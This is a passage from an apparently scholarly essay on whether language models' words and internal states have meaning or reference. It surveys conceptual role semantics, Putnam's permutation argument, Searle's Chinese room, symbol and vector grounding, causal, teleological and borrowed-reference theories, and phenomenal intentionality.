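where f⁻¹ undoes the shuffle. If f swaps 2 and 3 and leaves all other numbers alone, the machine turns 1 into 3, 3 into 2, and 2 into 4. Nothing about the machine has changed. Ellerman concludes that computers cannot add, and only rearrange marks in ways that people can read as addition.

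Ellerman is right that a link between "crate" and a record of crates is not a link to crates. Rapaport can agree, since he denies that thinking requires a link to the crates themselves. To refute him, Ellerman would have to show that people have more than links between words and records. He mostly assumes this, as when he says that his thought of his coffee cup is intrinsically about the cup. Like Searle, he makes only the hollow shell claim, so no test of performance could settle the disagreement.

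### Meaning as a role in a network

Syntactic semantics is a version of conceptual role semantics, the view that the meaning of a word or internal state is the part it plays in inference and its relations to other words and states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a state that represents kiwis because of its links to states for "bird" and "flightless". The state for "flightless" might combine negation with a state for flying under one's own power, and so on through a vast network.

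*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) uses this theory to answer critics who held that models trained only on text cannot have meanings because nothing connects their words to objects. The critics assumed that reference gives words their meaning. Piantadosi and Hill point out that "justice" has no obvious referent, and that people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists. Even "postage stamp" gets little of its meaning from the stamps we have seen. We can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house for very large packages, or stamps that intelligent ants make from pheromones. These are all stamps because, roughly, you pay for one and attach it to a letter or package so that someone will deliver it. Since people already understood that stamps are something you pay for, they knew at once that they could buy them with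 credit cards when those became a way to pay.

Another example is the equation f = ma, which relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. Most people who use it could not say what force or mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about the equation are not meaningless.

If this is right, we can tell whether a language model has meanings only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, not from its architecture or the fact that it trained on text. A model that has learned that people attach stamps to letters to get them delivered has acquired part of what "stamp" means. Piantadosi and Hill do not claim that language models have all of it. They treat reference as an optional part of a word's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others.

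Piantadosi and Hill's examples show that there is more to meaning than reference, but it is less clear that a system could have meaning with no reference at all. "Aphid-sized accordion" makes sense to people who have the words "aphid" and "accordion", which do refer to things, and the stamp example relies on letters and payments. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) starts from the opposite premise to Piantadosi and Hill's, taking nearly everyone to agree that meaning requires reference.

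Some of the disagreement is about what to call meaning. The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's reference, the thing it refers to, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people used both for a long time without knowing that. According to *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025), if meaning is reference alone, the representations in a text-only model are meaningless unless something connects them to the world indirectly. If sense also counts as meaning, they can have meaning in that sense-based way.

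The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a different problem. If a word's meaning depends on the whole network around it, and no two people have the same network, then no two people ever mean the same thing. Rapaport accepts this conclusion. He cites Bertrand Russell's remark that people who have walked along Piccadilly mean something different by the name from people who have only heard of it. Rapaport argues that conversation still works because small misunderstandings do no harm and people can sort out larger ones by talking. This answer requires some way for networks to be similar without being identical, and researchers can now measure such similarity, at least for neural networks.

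### Three names and any three things

Suppose you have three names, Ada, Bo and Cy, and a relation R. Ada bears R to Bo, Bo bears it to Cy, Ada bears it to Cy, and it never holds the other way round. This is true if R means "is taller than" and the names refer to three people from tallest to shortest. It is also true of three cities in order of population, or three spoons in a drawer from left to right. You can put any three things in some order, so the description fits any three things, and all you can learn from it is that at least three things exist.

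The mathematician Max Newman made this objection in 1928 to Russell's view that physics tells us only about the structure of the world. It applies just as well to the view that a symbol gets its reference from its place in a structure.

Adding more symbols does not always settle what they mean. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means AND only if it interacts in the right way with the symbols for TRUE and FALSE, so that "p AND q" is TRUE when both parts are TRUE and FALSE otherwise. But if we read TRUE as false and FALSE as true, the same table gives false only when both parts are false, which is how OR works. If we add symbols for OR and NOT, we can exchange AND with OR as well, and every rule still holds. The symbols' roles within the system, though definite, therefore do not determine which symbol means AND.

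The philosopher Hilary Putnam generalised the point with what *Structure and Categoricity* (2015) calls the permutation argument. We can start with any interpretation that makes all the right sentences true, change it so that "Paris" refers to Warsaw and "Warsaw" to Paris, and adjust every predicate to compensate. "Is the capital of France" now applies to Warsaw, as does "lies on the Seine". "Paris is the capital of France" is still true, and so is every other sentence that was true before, but the names refer to different cities.

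Putnam argued that we cannot single out one interpretation as better by saying that in it "Paris" really refers to Paris. He called this "just more theory", because it adds a sentence containing the word "refers", which we can reinterpret too. The argument applies to human languages as well as to programs, so it cannot by itself show that machines are worse off than people. If human words do refer to definite things, something other than the truth of our sentences must make them do so. *Structure and Categoricity* considers the suggestion that causal links between words and objects rule out the deviant interpretations.

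### How much does a richer structure narrow the choice?

These examples allow R to mean anything. Suppose instead that R must mean distance, and that Ada is 1 kilometre from Bo, Bo is 5 from Cy, and Ada is 6 from Cy. On a map of three unlabelled houses with those distances between them, only one of the six ways to assign the names fits. If Bo is exactly halfway between the other two, two ways fit, because you can swap Ada and Cy. The number of assignments that fit falls as the structure gets richer and rises with symmetry.

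Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match words to categories of images without using any paired examples. For each of ten categories, such as cats and aeroplanes, they averaged a vision model's vectors for images of that category, and separately averaged a language model's vectors for descriptions of it. They then searched for the pairing of words with image categories that made the distances between the averages in one model agree best with those in the other. Of the 3,628,800 possible pairings, a random one gets 10 percent of the words right on average. With the best vision model in their main test, the method got 80 percent right on one set of images and 100 percent on another.

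Accuracy fell as Schnaus and colleagues added categories. In the larger tests, they also chose categories that they already knew the two models arranged similarly, so we cannot infer from those results how well the method would work on an arbitrary vocabulary. They doubt that the method could match abstract concepts such as freedom of speech.

The experiment counters the claim that structure reveals almost nothing about what words stand for, but it does not rebut Putnam's argument. The researchers supplied the ten image categories and decided that closeness in one space should correspond to closeness in the other. Given both, structure determined most of the remaining mapping between the spaces, but a text-only model gets neither the categories nor that rule from its own structure.

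In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between models that all process text. An embedding model turns a passage into a vector, its embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Two models may give the same passage unrelated vectors. Jha and colleagues trained a translator on a million vectors from each of two models. The two sets came from different passages, so the training data never included two vectors for the same text. The translator learned to map both sets into a shared space and out again. It was trained to produce translations that a second network could not distinguish from genuine vectors, to recover the original vector after translating it there and back, and to preserve the similarities between vectors.

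To test the translator, they translated a passage's vector and ranked 8,192 vectors from the other model by closeness to the result. With a perfect translator, the vector for the same passage would always rank first.

| Translation | Right vector ranked first | Average rank of the right vector |
|---|---|---|
| Between text models | 82–100% | 1.0–5.2 |
| From text models to CLIP | 0–35% | 227–3,233 |
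| From CLIP to text models | 0–72% | 4.5–2,679 |
| Random guessing | about 0.01% | about 4,096 |

CLIP is a model trained partly on images. Between text models, the translated vectors had cosine similarities of 0.74 to 0.92 with the correct vectors, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. Some text models were so alike that their vectors matched without translation, but for models built on different base networks, untranslated vectors matched no better than chance. Training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts for each pair of models.

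These results help conceptual role semantics with Fodor and Lepore's problem. Models with different designs and training data develop structures similar enough to translate between without a dictionary, so it makes sense to say that two networks give a word nearly the same role. But the results are little evidence about reference. Every passage was text, and translating one model's vectors into another's no more connects words to the world than translating one dictionary into another does. If we exchanged the referents of "Paris" and "Warsaw" and adjusted everything else as Putnam does, the translator would work exactly as well.

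The weaker figures for CLIP fit into a wider dispute over whether vision and language models converge. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that these models converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that such convergence undermines the claim that symbols need sensory grounding. Other recent results suggest that the convergence is limited. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) finds that the measured similarity drops as the dataset grows, and describes the two kinds of model as "two differently organized maps". In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues find that no linear transformation aligns existing vision and language representations. They trace this to the data, so they do not expect larger models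 to fix it. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that better language models still align better with vision models if the image captions are clean and informative, but that this alignment is far weaker than the alignment between two models of the same kind.

Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a structure inside a system represents something only if the system uses the structure and succeeds at its tasks because the structure matches that thing. On this view, even perfect convergence would not be enough for representation. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog does not represent the asteroids, because the match doesn't help explain how it catches flies.

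A language model's internal states for countries and cities might match the real relation between countries and their capitals, or they might only match how often the names occur together in text. These patterns can differ, since people may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra. Williams proposes changing the model's internal geometry to fit one pattern better and then the other, and seeing which change improves its performance more. He argues that performance should be judged by how probable the model's text is if it was trained only to predict, and by how accurate its answers are if people also trained it to be truthful. The experiment could show which structure a model relies on, but we would still need to accept a theory like Williams's to conclude that relying on it amounts to meaning.

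### Does the wall run WordStar?

The argument so far has assumed that computers have syntax. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) denied this. On the usual definition, a computer needs states that we can treat as 0s and 1s, and almost anything has such states. Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He concluded that syntax is not a physical feature like mass, and that something has syntax only relative to an observer who treats it as having symbols.

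Shagrir recounts Putnam's 1988 argument that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states. For example, suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, and a rock passes through four slightly different physical states, r1 to r4. If we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the automaton does.

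Chalmers (1994), in *On implementing a computation*, replied that a system implements a computation only if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. A word processor must show a K when someone presses K, and would have shown a J if they had pressed J. The definitions of A and B only relabel what the rock did, so we can't learn from them what it would have done in other circumstances. The same is true of the wall. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects this appeal to what would have happened. But how a system would respond to different key presses seems obviously relevant to whether it is running a word processor.

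Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. He thought the deeper problem remained, because the physics of a machine never includes the fact that some voltage is a 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Georges Rey replied that a property can be absent from physics without depending on an observer. Physics does not define hearts either, yet Searle counts it as a plain fact that hearts pump blood.

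Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, and other critics of Searle argued in the 1980s that a running program, unlike an abstract one, is more than "syntax alone". Chalmers's reply supports them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that AI needs to get semantics from causes, and may never have had to get it from syntax. Similarly, we could describe a toaster as a device that rewrites white squares as dark ones, but this raises no philosophical problem about how it makes breakfast.

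Ellerman would not accept that this lets the computer grasp meaning. He thinks such arguments depend on mixing two senses of "program". When we say that a chess program considers its options, we are describing the program's intended interpretation, but the computer only carries out the program's formal steps. Boden's point shows that those steps have real effects, but it does not show what the steps are about.

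An electronic gate that gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high does so whether or not anyone is watching. If high stands for TRUE, the gate computes AND, and if low stands for TRUE, it computes OR. Its causal structure is as definite as Chalmers requires, but nothing inside it favours either reading. If each input is then connected to a sensor that gives a high voltage when a lift doorway is clear, and the output to the motor that closes the doors, those connections make it natural to say that a high input means "clear".

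## Must symbols be connected to the world, and what would count as a connection?

In the lift, the connections to a doorway sensor and a motor gave us a reason to read a high voltage as "clear". Grounding is whatever connects symbols or internal states to things other than symbols, so that they are about those things. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that a machine's symbols have no meaning of their own without such a connection, and proposed a way to provide one.

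### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad's symbol grounding problem is how symbols in a system could get their meaning from anything other than more symbols. Someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese faces the same problem, because looking up a word leads only to characters they can't read, and looking those up leads to more. As *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes Harnad, the interpretation of the symbols should be "intrinsic to the system, rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

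Harnad built on Searle's Chinese room, but his problem is narrower. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Searle asked whether a machine understands, while Harnad asked how its symbols could have meaning, whether or not it understands anything. Harnad also limited his problem to purely symbolic systems and thought it had a solution.

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network, with links from the words in each definition to the word they define. If a tiny dictionary defines "big" as "large", and both "large" and "vast" as "big", someone who knows none of the three words can't learn any of them from it, but someone who already knows "big" can learn the other two. In a blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad estimates that a person would need to know about 1,000 words to learn all the others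 in a real dictionary from their definitions. Those 1,000 words must get their meaning in some other way.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises Harnad's proposal that perception connects symbols to the world in stages. The senses first produce icons, analogue copies of the patterns that objects cast on the sense organs. By comparing icons, a system can tell two animals apart and judge how alike they look. It then learns which features all horses share and other animals lack, so that it can identify a horse it has never seen before. The word "horse" becomes the name of that category. Other words can get their meaning from combinations of such names. A child who can identify horses and stripes can recognise the first zebra she sees if she has heard that a zebra is a horse with stripes. Harnad expected a neural network to learn the categories and a symbol system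 to combine their names.

This proposal is attractive partly because we can test it by showing the system a zebra. But Coelho Mollo and Millière object that an icon is one more internal state, and we can ask what makes it an icon of a horse. If it is one because it resembles a horse, then it should also be an icon of a good photograph of a horse, since it resembles that too.

### A camera for the Chinese room

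Searle had considered a similar idea ten years earlier. According to the robot reply, a program in a computer may not understand "hamburger", but the same program would if it controlled a robot that could see hamburgers, pick them up and cook them. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from a camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's arms and legs, but he doesn't know this and follows the same rules as before. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) summarizes his view as being that the added sense organs supply "just more Chinese".

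The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied in 1980 that Searle had ruled out only one kind of causal link, the kind that runs through a man sitting in the robot's head. Some causal link presumably connects hamburgers with people's thoughts about them, and Searle gave no reason why a robot couldn't have the same kind. Searle's example also has the same weakness as the original room, because his ignorance of where the characters come from is evidence about him, not about the robot.

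Fodor's reply leaves open which links are the right ones. A camera and a motor are not enough. *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) gives the example of Shakey, a robot from the early 1970s that could perceive its surroundings, interpret sentences and carry out plans. Its programmers had worked out by hand how its symbols related to things, so on this account its semantics came from the programmers. The drinks machine also had causal contact with coins, but that didn't settle whether its state meant quarters or balboas.

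### Causes and mistakes

The simplest theory is that an internal state means whatever causes it. Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke, and a state that horses cause would be about horses in the same way. But meaning must allow for mistakes. On a dark night, you might mistake a cow for a horse because the cow causes the state that horses usually cause. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "horse, or cow on a dark night", and you made no mistake.

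Fodor later proposed that mistakes depend on the correct cases. Cows on dark nights cause the state only because horses do, so if horses no longer caused it, cows wouldn't either. But horses would still cause it if no cow ever did, and this asymmetry is why the state means "horse".

A language model trained only on text is connected to horses only through a long causal chain, in which horses affected people, people wrote about horses, and their writing shaped the model's weights. Fodor's test seems to imply that the model's state is about the word "horse", because the state would still respond to that word if people had always used it for something else. But the test raises a similar doubt about people, whose mental states respond to light from a horse and would respond to the same light from a perfect hologram. A causal theory has to explain why a state is about the horse and not about the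 light or the word, which are also in the chain.

### What a state is for

Ruth Millikan and other philosophers answer this by asking what a state is for. Hearts make a noise and pump blood, but their function is to pump blood, because pumping blood helped past animals survive and so explains why animals have hearts today. In the same way, a signal can have the function of corresponding to something. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers take cover. Taking cover helps them only if there is danger, so Millikan concludes that the splash means danger, even if most splashes are false alarms. A false alarm is a mistake because the splash doesn't correspond to danger, as past splashes did when they helped beavers survive.

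Learning can also create functions. Fred Dretske's example was a jay that eats a monarch butterfly and gets sick. A state in the bird that already responded to the monarch's markings now makes the bird keep away, and it does so because it indicates monarchs. The state has thus acquired the function of indicating monarchs. If the bird later avoids a different butterfly with similar markings, the state has misrepresented that butterfly as a monarch.

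What a language model's internal states have the function of tracking depends on how success was defined in its training. If the model was trained only to predict text, success means predicting the next word correctly. If most writers wrongly name Sydney as Australia's capital, the model does well by predicting "Sydney", so the states that help it do this seem to have the function of tracking what people write.

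Van Hateren (2015), in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized*, sets a stricter condition. He proposes that an organism keeps an internal estimate of its fitness, meaning its expected rate of reproduction. The organism changes its behaviour little when the estimate is high, but makes larger random changes when it is low, because carrying on as before would then probably be fatal. The estimate is about the organism's true fitness, since lineages whose estimates bore no relation to it would have died out. States that contribute to the estimate, such as one for "danger", get their aboutness from it, and they can be wrong. On this view, sensors and motors don't give a robot aboutness. Van Hateren leaves open whether goals that don't serve self-reproduction could provide it, and he thinks people probably wouldn't accept machines that reproduce themselves.

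His theory explains how living things could have come to represent their surroundings, but not why representation could arise only in that way. The jay's learning also gives a state a standard of success and failure, within the bird's own lifetime.

### The vector grounding problem

Harnad thought that neural networks could help ground symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the networks face the same problem themselves. A language model turns words into vectors and vectors into other vectors, and it is no clearer how a vector could be about a dog than how a symbol could. They call this the vector grounding problem. Researchers who discuss it often talk past one another because they use "grounding" for at least five different things:

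| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements involving dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a database |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other kinds connect one representation to another, which leaves open what makes the second one about dogs. Relational grounding is what the previous section called conceptual role, and they allow that it may be enough for words such as "and", which don't refer to things in the world.

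Harnad agrees that the problem is connecting words with their referents. In *Vector Grounding?* he writes that "apples" is directly grounded for him if he can recognise and handle apples in the world. So both sides want a connection to the apples themselves, but they disagree about whether it can be made entirely through other people.

The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. The system's states must carry information about the world through some causal route, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying it. The first condition is fairly easy for a language model to meet. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think and talk about it because of what others have told them. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as a further link in this chain of communication.

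For the second condition, they rely mainly on the training that follows text prediction. Suppose human judges are asked to compare two answers about Australia's capital, and they prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" because it is true. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answer more probable. Over many such comparisons, training strengthens the states that carry information about the facts, because this information leads to true answers. Those states acquire the function of tracking the facts, so if one of them later leads the model to say "Sydney", it has misrepresented the world. The states can have this function even if the model isn't very accurate, just as the beavers' splashes can have theirs without being very accurate.

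More tentatively, they argue that text prediction can sometimes be enough. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so tracking the situation may be more efficient for a network than memorising the descriptions. They think this is most likely in games with strict rules, where the positions on a board determine which moves can come next.

None of this is meant to show that language models understand language or are conscious. On this theory, cells in the visual cortex represent edges, and nobody thinks they know what an edge is. A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's later blog post on the paper objects that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. The theory may well imply that such controllers represent things too, but that is a problem only for someone who expects representation to be rare or to bring understanding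 with it.

### Facts, or what the judges believe?

Human judges can't compare an answer with the world directly, so they prefer the answers they believe to be true. If they all thought Sydney was Australia's capital, training would strengthen whatever led the model to say "Sydney". *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that a model that has only learned to predict text represents statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects its representations towards human beliefs. On this view, neither stage of training gives the model representations of the world itself.

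This is a serious objection to the argument from human feedback, but it may also rule out thoughts that most people would accept as being about the world. A pupil who has never been to Australia also gets marks for agreeing with the teacher, and few people would conclude that the pupil's thoughts are about the teacher's beliefs rather than about Australia. A defender of the objection can reply that the pupil has other thoughts, about desks and lunch, whose success never depended on a teacher. The objection is also weaker for tasks that don't need a human judge. When developers reward a model for writing programs that pass automatic tests, the reward depends on what the programs do, whatever anyone believes about them. The model's internal states that help it pass the tests would have the function of tracking how programs behave, although that is a small part of the world.

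The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning changes a model's abilities too little to be what gives its states meaning. In the 2025 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states have meaning are separate questions. On their theory, simple animals have states with meaning, and a complex system could produce impressive output without having such states.

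Coelho Mollo and Millière separate the two questions most clearly with a thought experiment. Developers train one model in the usual way. A second model is never trained, but its random weights happen to match the first model's exactly. The two would answer every question in the same way, and nobody could tell them apart by examining their internal workings. Yet Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the first has grounded states, because nothing selected the states of the second. A short period of further training would begin to ground the second model's states too.

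Anyone who accepts this has to look for evidence of meaning in a system's history as well as its behaviour and internal states. This evidence exists for AI systems, since developers can record what they trained a model on and what they rewarded. But general intelligence can't need this kind of grounding to perform well, because the accidental copy would perform exactly as well without it. In practice, nobody gets a capable model by accident, so capable models will nearly always have a history of selection.

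### Borrowing reference from other speakers

Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. When he said "elm" he still meant elms, because he deferred to people in his community who could tell the difference. Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names. Someone names a baby, others pick up the name from the parents, and it passes from speaker to speaker. Many people know of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms about numbers. Richard Dedekind discovered them first, so what these people believe about Peano is false, but they are still talking about Peano.

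If reference works in this way, a language model may not need any contact with Peano to refer to him, as Mandelkern and Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*. Rhee (2026) explains in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that they regard the model's inputs as strings with histories of referential use. The name "Peano" appears in the inputs because people used it to talk about Peano, and it appears in the model's output because it appeared in the inputs. If ants crawling over sand happened to trace the letters of "Peano", the marks would have no such history and wouldn't refer to anyone. Rhee also describes a stronger version of the argument by Koch, who holds that language models can inherit reference for proper names and certain other terms.

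In *On the referential capacity of language models* (2024), a reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy accept the argument for a narrow class of expressions, including names such as "Peano", but warn against generalising from it. A chain of speakers leading back to one Italian mathematician is easy to picture, but it is much harder to say what a chain for "although" or "unfair" would lead back to. That the argument works for names therefore doesn't show that a model's sentences have meaning as a whole.

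Intentions are another difficulty. Kripke required each speaker who picks up a name to intend to use it as the previous speaker did. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you have broken the chain. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that words have many possible interpretations, that only a speaker's intentions can settle which one is correct, and that language models have no such intentions. But philosophers developed these theories by thinking about people, so the theories may include features that matter only for people. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever therefore propose looking for a more general version that could also apply to AI systems. On that approach, intention might be just one way of keeping a word's use in line with its past use, and training might be another.

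A language model reproduces established usage very reliably and seldom gives a name a new referent unless asked. If the intention to use a name as others do is there to keep the chain of communication unbroken, training achieves the same thing. If the intention matters because meaning something is an act only an agent can perform, reliable usage can't replace it. Kripke's examples don't settle which is right, because they involve only people.

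Harnad accepts that most words get their meaning from other people's words, but denies that all of them could. A person who has been blind from birth can learn a great deal about colour from sighted people. On his account, she understands what they tell her because she has grounded enough other words in her own experience of touch, sound and movement. Putnam, too, had seen and touched trees. A text-only model has no such experience to build on. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a model's complete dependence on other people differs substantially from the human case, but they don't think it prevents reference.

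Harnad's dictionary argument shows that someone must connect some words to things without using other words. People have done that, but the argument doesn't show that every user of the words must do it again. The elm example suggests that a speaker can refer to elms without doing so. Picking out an elm in a wood does require it, and Putnam himself couldn't do that. Harnad ties meaning to this ability, while Kripke and Putnam separate the two, so the same model can refer to elms by Kripke and Putnam's standard and fail to mean anything by Harnad's.

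Rhee accepts that reference can pass through text, but thinks that a chain of past uses doesn't adequately explain how a model uses one meaning of a word and not another, such as Paris in France rather than Paris in Texas. He proposes that a word refers through a "referential profile", a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings and habits of correction that together lead to a particular thing. We can't look into other people's minds, so we judge what their words refer to by whether they can tell similar cases apart, accept corrections and return to the same subject later. Rhee argues that training a language model turns the traces of human profiles in text into numerical relations. A model has a limited number of dimensions, so many profiles have to share them, and the context brings out the right one. He calls the result derivative reference and says it is not the same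 as human reference.

Researchers can look for profiles both in conversation and inside a model, but profiles can't replace the chain of past uses. A profile consists largely of relations between words, and Putnam's exchange of Paris and Warsaw showed that these relations can all stay the same while the referents change. If Rhee's account avoids this problem, it is because the profile came from people who were dealing with Paris.

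### Pictures, robot bodies and tools

Whether a model becomes grounded once it can see or move depends on the theory. If we inherit the reference of names from other speakers, a camera makes no difference to whether "Peano" refers to Peano. A causal theory might count a camera as progress, since light from a horse is a more direct link to the horse than a sentence about it. Harnad requires the ability to recognise and handle things. A robot could have that ability, but a model that only sorts photographs would have at most part of it. If Searle's answer to the robot reply is right, new sensors only give the system more symbols.

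On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, the type of input doesn't matter in itself. They illustrate this with an imaginary brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. Millions of people have one from birth, and engineers train a network on the recordings to predict the next few seconds of experience. The network would connect the word "football" with the sight of the pitch, the sound of the ball and the movement of a kick. It would have far more information about the world than a language model, but it would have learned only to continue recordings of other people's lives, much as a language model learns only to continue text.

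Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the same reasoning to CLIP, the image and text model that appeared in the translation experiment. They doubt that learning to match pictures with captions gave CLIP's states the function of representing anything beyond the match. This seems too strict by their own standards. Detecting whether a photograph shows a dog helps CLIP match it with a caption about a dog. If predicting moves in a game can select states that track the board, then matching captions can presumably select states that track dogs.

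Their treatment of robots is more convincing. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and a robot carries them out. The robot's successes and failures never changed the language model, so its states mean whatever they meant before. By contrast, in 2020 Hill and colleagues trained an agent in a simulated room, where it looked at unfamiliar objects and received their names, such as "dax". After the objects moved to new places, the agent got a reward if it picked up the one it was told to. Success depended on connecting the word with the right object, at least within the simulation.

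In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe newer robots that are closer to the second case. Developers train models such as Google's Gemini Robotics on images, language, the robot's joint positions and records of its actions. Training preserves some of the model's internal states because they help the robot change its surroundings as intended. Such a robot would also come closer to meeting Harnad's requirement, though he asks for a machine that could pass as human in everything it does over a lifetime.

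Tool use raises the same issue for systems without a body. Suppose a language model answers a question about today's temperature by calling a program that reads a thermometer. Its answer now depends on the actual temperature, much as the ordering program's purchases depended on the number of crates on the shelf. By Newell's definition, the reading designates the temperature. But the tool changes only the information that reaches the model. The model's weights stay the same, and so do the functions of its states. Training can change those functions. *Agentic Large Language Models* defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt. A model whose developers reward it for completing real tasks with its tools fits this definition, and its states can acquire functions that depend on what happens outside the text.

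It is less clear what has the meaning in such systems. An agent may combine a language model with a search engine, a store of notes and a program that decides when to call each of them. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the model, to one of the other parts or to the whole arrangement, and suggest that different parts may acquire different contents because they have different histories. They also warn that these contents need not match human concepts. Training may select a state because it tracks something useful for prediction or reward, and human languages may have no word for that thing. A researcher who labels a state "Paris" could then be mistaken about what it represents, even if it does represent something.

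## Does meaning require conscious experience?

Grounding theories explain how a state could be about horses without mentioning what it is like to see one. Some philosophers think this leaves out the source of meaning, because a state has original meaning only if it is conscious or depends in the right way on states that are. By consciousness they mean phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, such as what it is like to have a toothache. If they are right, sensors, a robot body and a history of training would not be enough to give a machine's states original meaning.

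### How Searle's conclusion changed

In 1980 Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. By 2010 he was writing that the Chinese room had shown that running a program is "not by itself sufficient for consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the original argument does not directly support the claim about consciousness. The man in the room is conscious the whole time and lacks only an understanding of Chinese. To reach that conclusion, Searle needs a further premise linking understanding to consciousness. Without it, someone could hold that a program can create understanding without creating consciousness, or that a robot could be as conscious as a dog but understand no language.

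Daniel Dennett accused Searle of confusing the claim that you can't get semantics from syntax with the claim that you can't get *consciousness* of semantics from syntax. An entry in a warehouse program might be about the crates on a shelf even if nothing in the program is aware that the entry is about them.

Searle argued in the early 1990s that meaning depends on consciousness. People think about a thing in some way, which he called the thought's aspectual shape. For example, you can think of Venus as the morning star without thinking of it as the evening star. Searle claimed that facts about unconscious brain processes, behaviour or surroundings could not determine which way you are thinking of it, and that only consciousness could. He concluded that an unconscious belief has a definite content only because it can give rise to conscious thoughts.

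According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), Robert Van Gulick replied that Searle's notion of aspectual shape already includes consciousness, and that the argument fails if the notion is more neutral. A program could have one record for the morning star, linked to dawn, and another for the evening star, linked to dusk. If nothing connected the two records, the program would answer questions about one without using what it had stored about the other. A conceptual role theorist would say that the records represent Venus in two different ways. Searle would deny that they represent anything in their own right, but his argument was supposed to show that.

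### Experience as the source of aboutness

Searle's view is one version of what philosophers now call the phenomenal intentionality theory. In its weakest form, the theory says that some states are about things simply because of what it is like to be in them. Most defenders add that all other aboutness depends at least partly on such states, and a few say that there is no other aboutness. In *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, Kriegel says that aboutness enters the world with a certain kind of experience and can then be "passed around" to things that have no experience, such as ink marks. Terence Horgan took the real lesson of the Chinese room to be that "genuine original intentionality requires the presence of internal states with intrinsic phenomenal character".

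Horgan and Tienson argued for the weakest form in 2002. When you see a red pen on a table, you experience the red as the colour of an object at a certain place in a room. The experience seems to be about a pen without anyone having to interpret it. They claim that thoughts have their own feel too. "Visiting relatives can be boring" may be about going to see your relatives or about relatives who come to see you, and they say the two readings feel different even though the words are the same. They conclude that two creatures with exactly the same experiences throughout their lives would share many beliefs.

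Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, reply that this does not follow even for beliefs about what we perceive, and that there is reason to doubt it for other beliefs. Other critics think mental images explain the difference between the two readings. Perhaps you picture a suitcase the first time and a doorbell the second. Robert Wilson twice tried thinking that George Bush was president. The first time, he had the sights and sounds of a speech in mind. The second time, after a short break, he noticed nothing distinctly Bush-like. Defenders report richer experiences when they think, and nobody has found a way to settle who describes thought correctly.

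Even if Horgan and Tienson are right, they have shown only that experience is one source of meaning, and a machine without experience might get meaning from another source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the theory is about states that actually exist and can allow for possible states that have nothing to do with experience. The theory could therefore be true of every mind so far without ruling out meaning in a future unconscious machine.

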